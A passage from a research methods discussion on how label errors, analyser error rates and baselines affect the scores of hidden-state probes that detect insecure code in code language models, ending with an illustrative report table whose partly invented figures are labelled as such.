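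Label error makes little difference to the SVEN scores. The published label accuracy for SVEN's vulnerable functions is 94%. If every "secure" label is correct, the attenuation factor is 0.94, and correcting for it raises the best score from 0.846 to 0.87. If 6% of the "secure" labels are wrong too, the corrected score is 0.89. With only 152 functions, the sampling error is about ±0.06, which is larger than either correction.

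The PatchEval scores are harder to interpret, because a win rate near chance is compatible with almost any label quality. Even the best result, 66.9%, is possible with up to 66% of the pairs empty. The real share is probably far lower, because the 147 pairs cover only vulnerabilities that developers fixed by changing a single function. This excludes functions that a larger patch changed only incidentally.

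The probes also did somewhat better on familiar types of weakness than on unfamiliar ones, and worse labels for the unfamiliar types are unlikely to be the main cause. On all the PatchEval cases, including those with several changed functions, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B's win rate was 79.8% for familiar types and 69.4% for unfamiliar ones. Extra empty pairs would explain that drop if they multiplied the win rate's distance from 50% by 0.65. But all five probes were tested on the same pairs, so the same factor should have lowered Llama-3.1 8B's win rate from 66.3% to about 61%. Its actual win rate on unfamiliar types was 66.7%, though each of these win rates is uncertain by six or seven points.

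The lack of a word-frequency baseline in Wiryadi matters more. Wiryadi compared the probes with the same models' answers to a direct question about the code. That is a useful test of whether probing beats prompting, but it doesn't show whether the probe needs the hidden states. Cichoń and Dmitruk's word-frequency baseline scored 64% on their length-matched pairs, in the middle of Wiryadi's range. This is only a warning, because the languages and training data differ, but running the same baseline on the Python pairs would take little compute.

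Function length could also contribute to the scores. Four of the five probes read the maximum of each hidden-state dimension over the whole function, and those maxima tend to rise as a function gets longer.

### Analyser labels on model-written code

Published probes scored on analyser or judge verdicts for model-written code are hard to find. The closest example is the linear-corrections study by Yu and colleagues, who trained and scored their probes on SVEN. The probes correctly classified 69%, 79% and 82% of functions for the 3B, 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. Correcting for SVEN's label errors raises the last figure only to about 84%.

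Yu and colleagues then used the probes to push the models towards safer code, and counted a generated program as secure if CodeQL found none of the main weaknesses in it. For the 7B model, the share of programs counted as secure rose from 76.8% to 85.7%. With the CodeQL error rates from Firouzi and Ghafari's study, this would mean that the true vulnerability rate fell from 53% to 14%. But CodeQL would give the same results if the rate stayed at 53% and the method lowered CodeQL's sensitivity from 0.34 to 0.17, for example by making models write flaws in forms that its rules miss. The borrowed error rates are rough, so neither explanation is very reliable. Expert labels on a random sample of programs from before and after the change could show which is closer to the truth.

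A reader can work out in advance the highest plausible score for a probe evaluated on CodeQL's labels. On the programs in Firouzi and Ghafari's study, CodeQL's PPV was 0.67 and its NPV was about 0.68, so the attenuation factor is 0.35. If the probe's errors are independent of CodeQL's, a perfect probe would have a measured AUROC of 0.67, and a probe with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.60. A published score of 0.85 on similar code would therefore suggest that the probe shares CodeQL's errors, or that CodeQL's error rates were different there. The same calculation works for a language-model judge once its error rates have been measured on a gold set.

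An overall factor can still hide large differences between weaknesses. Morkonda and colleagues found no CodeQL query for three CWEs, so a probe scored against CodeQL labels would only lose points for detecting those three perfectly.

### What to publish with a score

Readers can check much of this from some published results. Lbath and Amini report an accuracy of 60.0% on PrimeVul's 435 test pairs, with an interval from 57.8% to 62.2%. Their probe labelled both versions correctly in 22.3% of pairs, reversed them in 2.3%, and gave both versions the same verdict in the rest. It was therefore right in 91% of the pairs it separated. If it separates empty pairs as often as genuine ones, and matches the labels in half of the empty pairs it separates, then at most 19% of the pairs are empty, and correcting for label error would raise the 60.0% to about 62% at most. The usual caution about patches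 applies, especially since part of the probe's training rewarded it for ranking each vulnerable function above its fixed version.

They also scored three static analysers against the same labels, and all three were close to chance, at about 51%. In cross-validation, keeping each project entirely in the training or the test data lowered the probe's accuracy by 1.3 to 2.7 points. Choosing its layers using only the training data changed its accuracy by less than half a point. The probe's accuracy was 6 points lower on the final test set than in cross-validation, which they attribute to newer code in the test set.

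Every score should appear next to the share of programs that the probe flags. Cichoń and Dmitruk compared seven language models' verdicts on six datasets that pair two versions of each function. The F1 score, which combines PPV and sensitivity, closely tracked how often a model flagged both versions (a rank correlation of 0.86) but had almost no relation to how often it got both right (0.16). Flagging everything in a balanced set gives an F1 of 0.67.

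Baselines scored on the same labels also help readers who don't know how good the labels are, because independent label errors don't change the ratio of the baseline's margin above chance to the probe's. For example, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's code for 444 programming tasks would be correct, not whether it would be secure. The probe's AUROC was 0.881 and prompt length alone gave 0.657, so the baseline was 41% as far above chance as the probe.

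#### A filled-in report

The form below is for the running example and uses the exploit verdict as the true label. The analysers' verdicts come from A.S.E 2.0. The probe, the expert labels, the word-count baseline and the results by type of weakness are invented. The probe gives only yes-or-no verdicts.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Definition | The program contains its task's target weakness, and an attacker can exploit it in the original project |
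| Programs | 28,984 working programs that six models wrote for 145 tasks from 51 projects |
| Labeller | CodeQL and Joern with queries for the target weakness; they flag 52.0% |
| Probe | Trained on expert labels from other projects, with no analyser verdicts; flags 65.4% |
| Gold set | 200 programs, 50 from each combination of analyser and probe verdicts, weighted by their chance of selection; two experts, blind to both verdicts; none undecided |
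| Vulnerability rate | 76% ± 5 points |
| Labeller's error rates | Sensitivity 0.60 ± 0.03, specificity 0.72 ± 0.09; PPV 0.87 ± 0.05, NPV 0.36 ± 0.07 |
| Raw score on the analysers' labels | Accuracy 57.9%, AUROC 0.573 |
| Score on the gold set | Accuracy 79.9% ± 4.5 points, AUROC 0.80 ± 0.07 |
| AUROC corrected with the error rates | 0.81, with a range from 0.72 to just over 1 |
| Shared-error check: chance that a flagged program scores above a passed one | 0.50 ± 0.04 among vulnerable programs, 0.52 ± 0.14 among secure ones |
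| Baselines on the gold set | Calling everything vulnerable: accuracy 76%, AUROC 0.50. The analysers: accuracy 63%, AUROC 0.66. Word counts: AUROC 0.70 |
| Accuracy by type of weakness | Memory safety 82% ± 8 points, injection 84% ± 9, access control 71% ± 15, other 76% ± 20 |

The gold-set score is the one to report in an abstract. The corrected AUROC is a useful cross-check, but its range is too wide to support a claim, and it is valid only if the errors are independent. The shared-error check is reassuring for vulnerable programs, which matter most at this vulnerability rate, but it is too imprecise to rule out moderate error sharing for secure programs.

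The probe's accuracy is only 4 points higher than that of the rule "call everything vulnerable", with an interval of about 6 points either way, so these 200 labels don't show that the probe is more accurate than the rule. The probe's AUROC is clearly above the rule's 0.50, so it is worth reporting both measures.

All the intervals apply to these 145 tasks. For new tasks, the accuracy interval would be about 6.5 points either way, if results within a task again have a correlation of 0.5.

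The last row is the least certain. It groups the CWEs into four broad types because 200 programs are too few to score each CWE separately. Even then, the 13-point difference between injection and access control has an interval of about ±18 points. Showing that a probe is worse at one type of weakness by this much requires at least 80 gold programs of each type, and more if many of them come from the same task.
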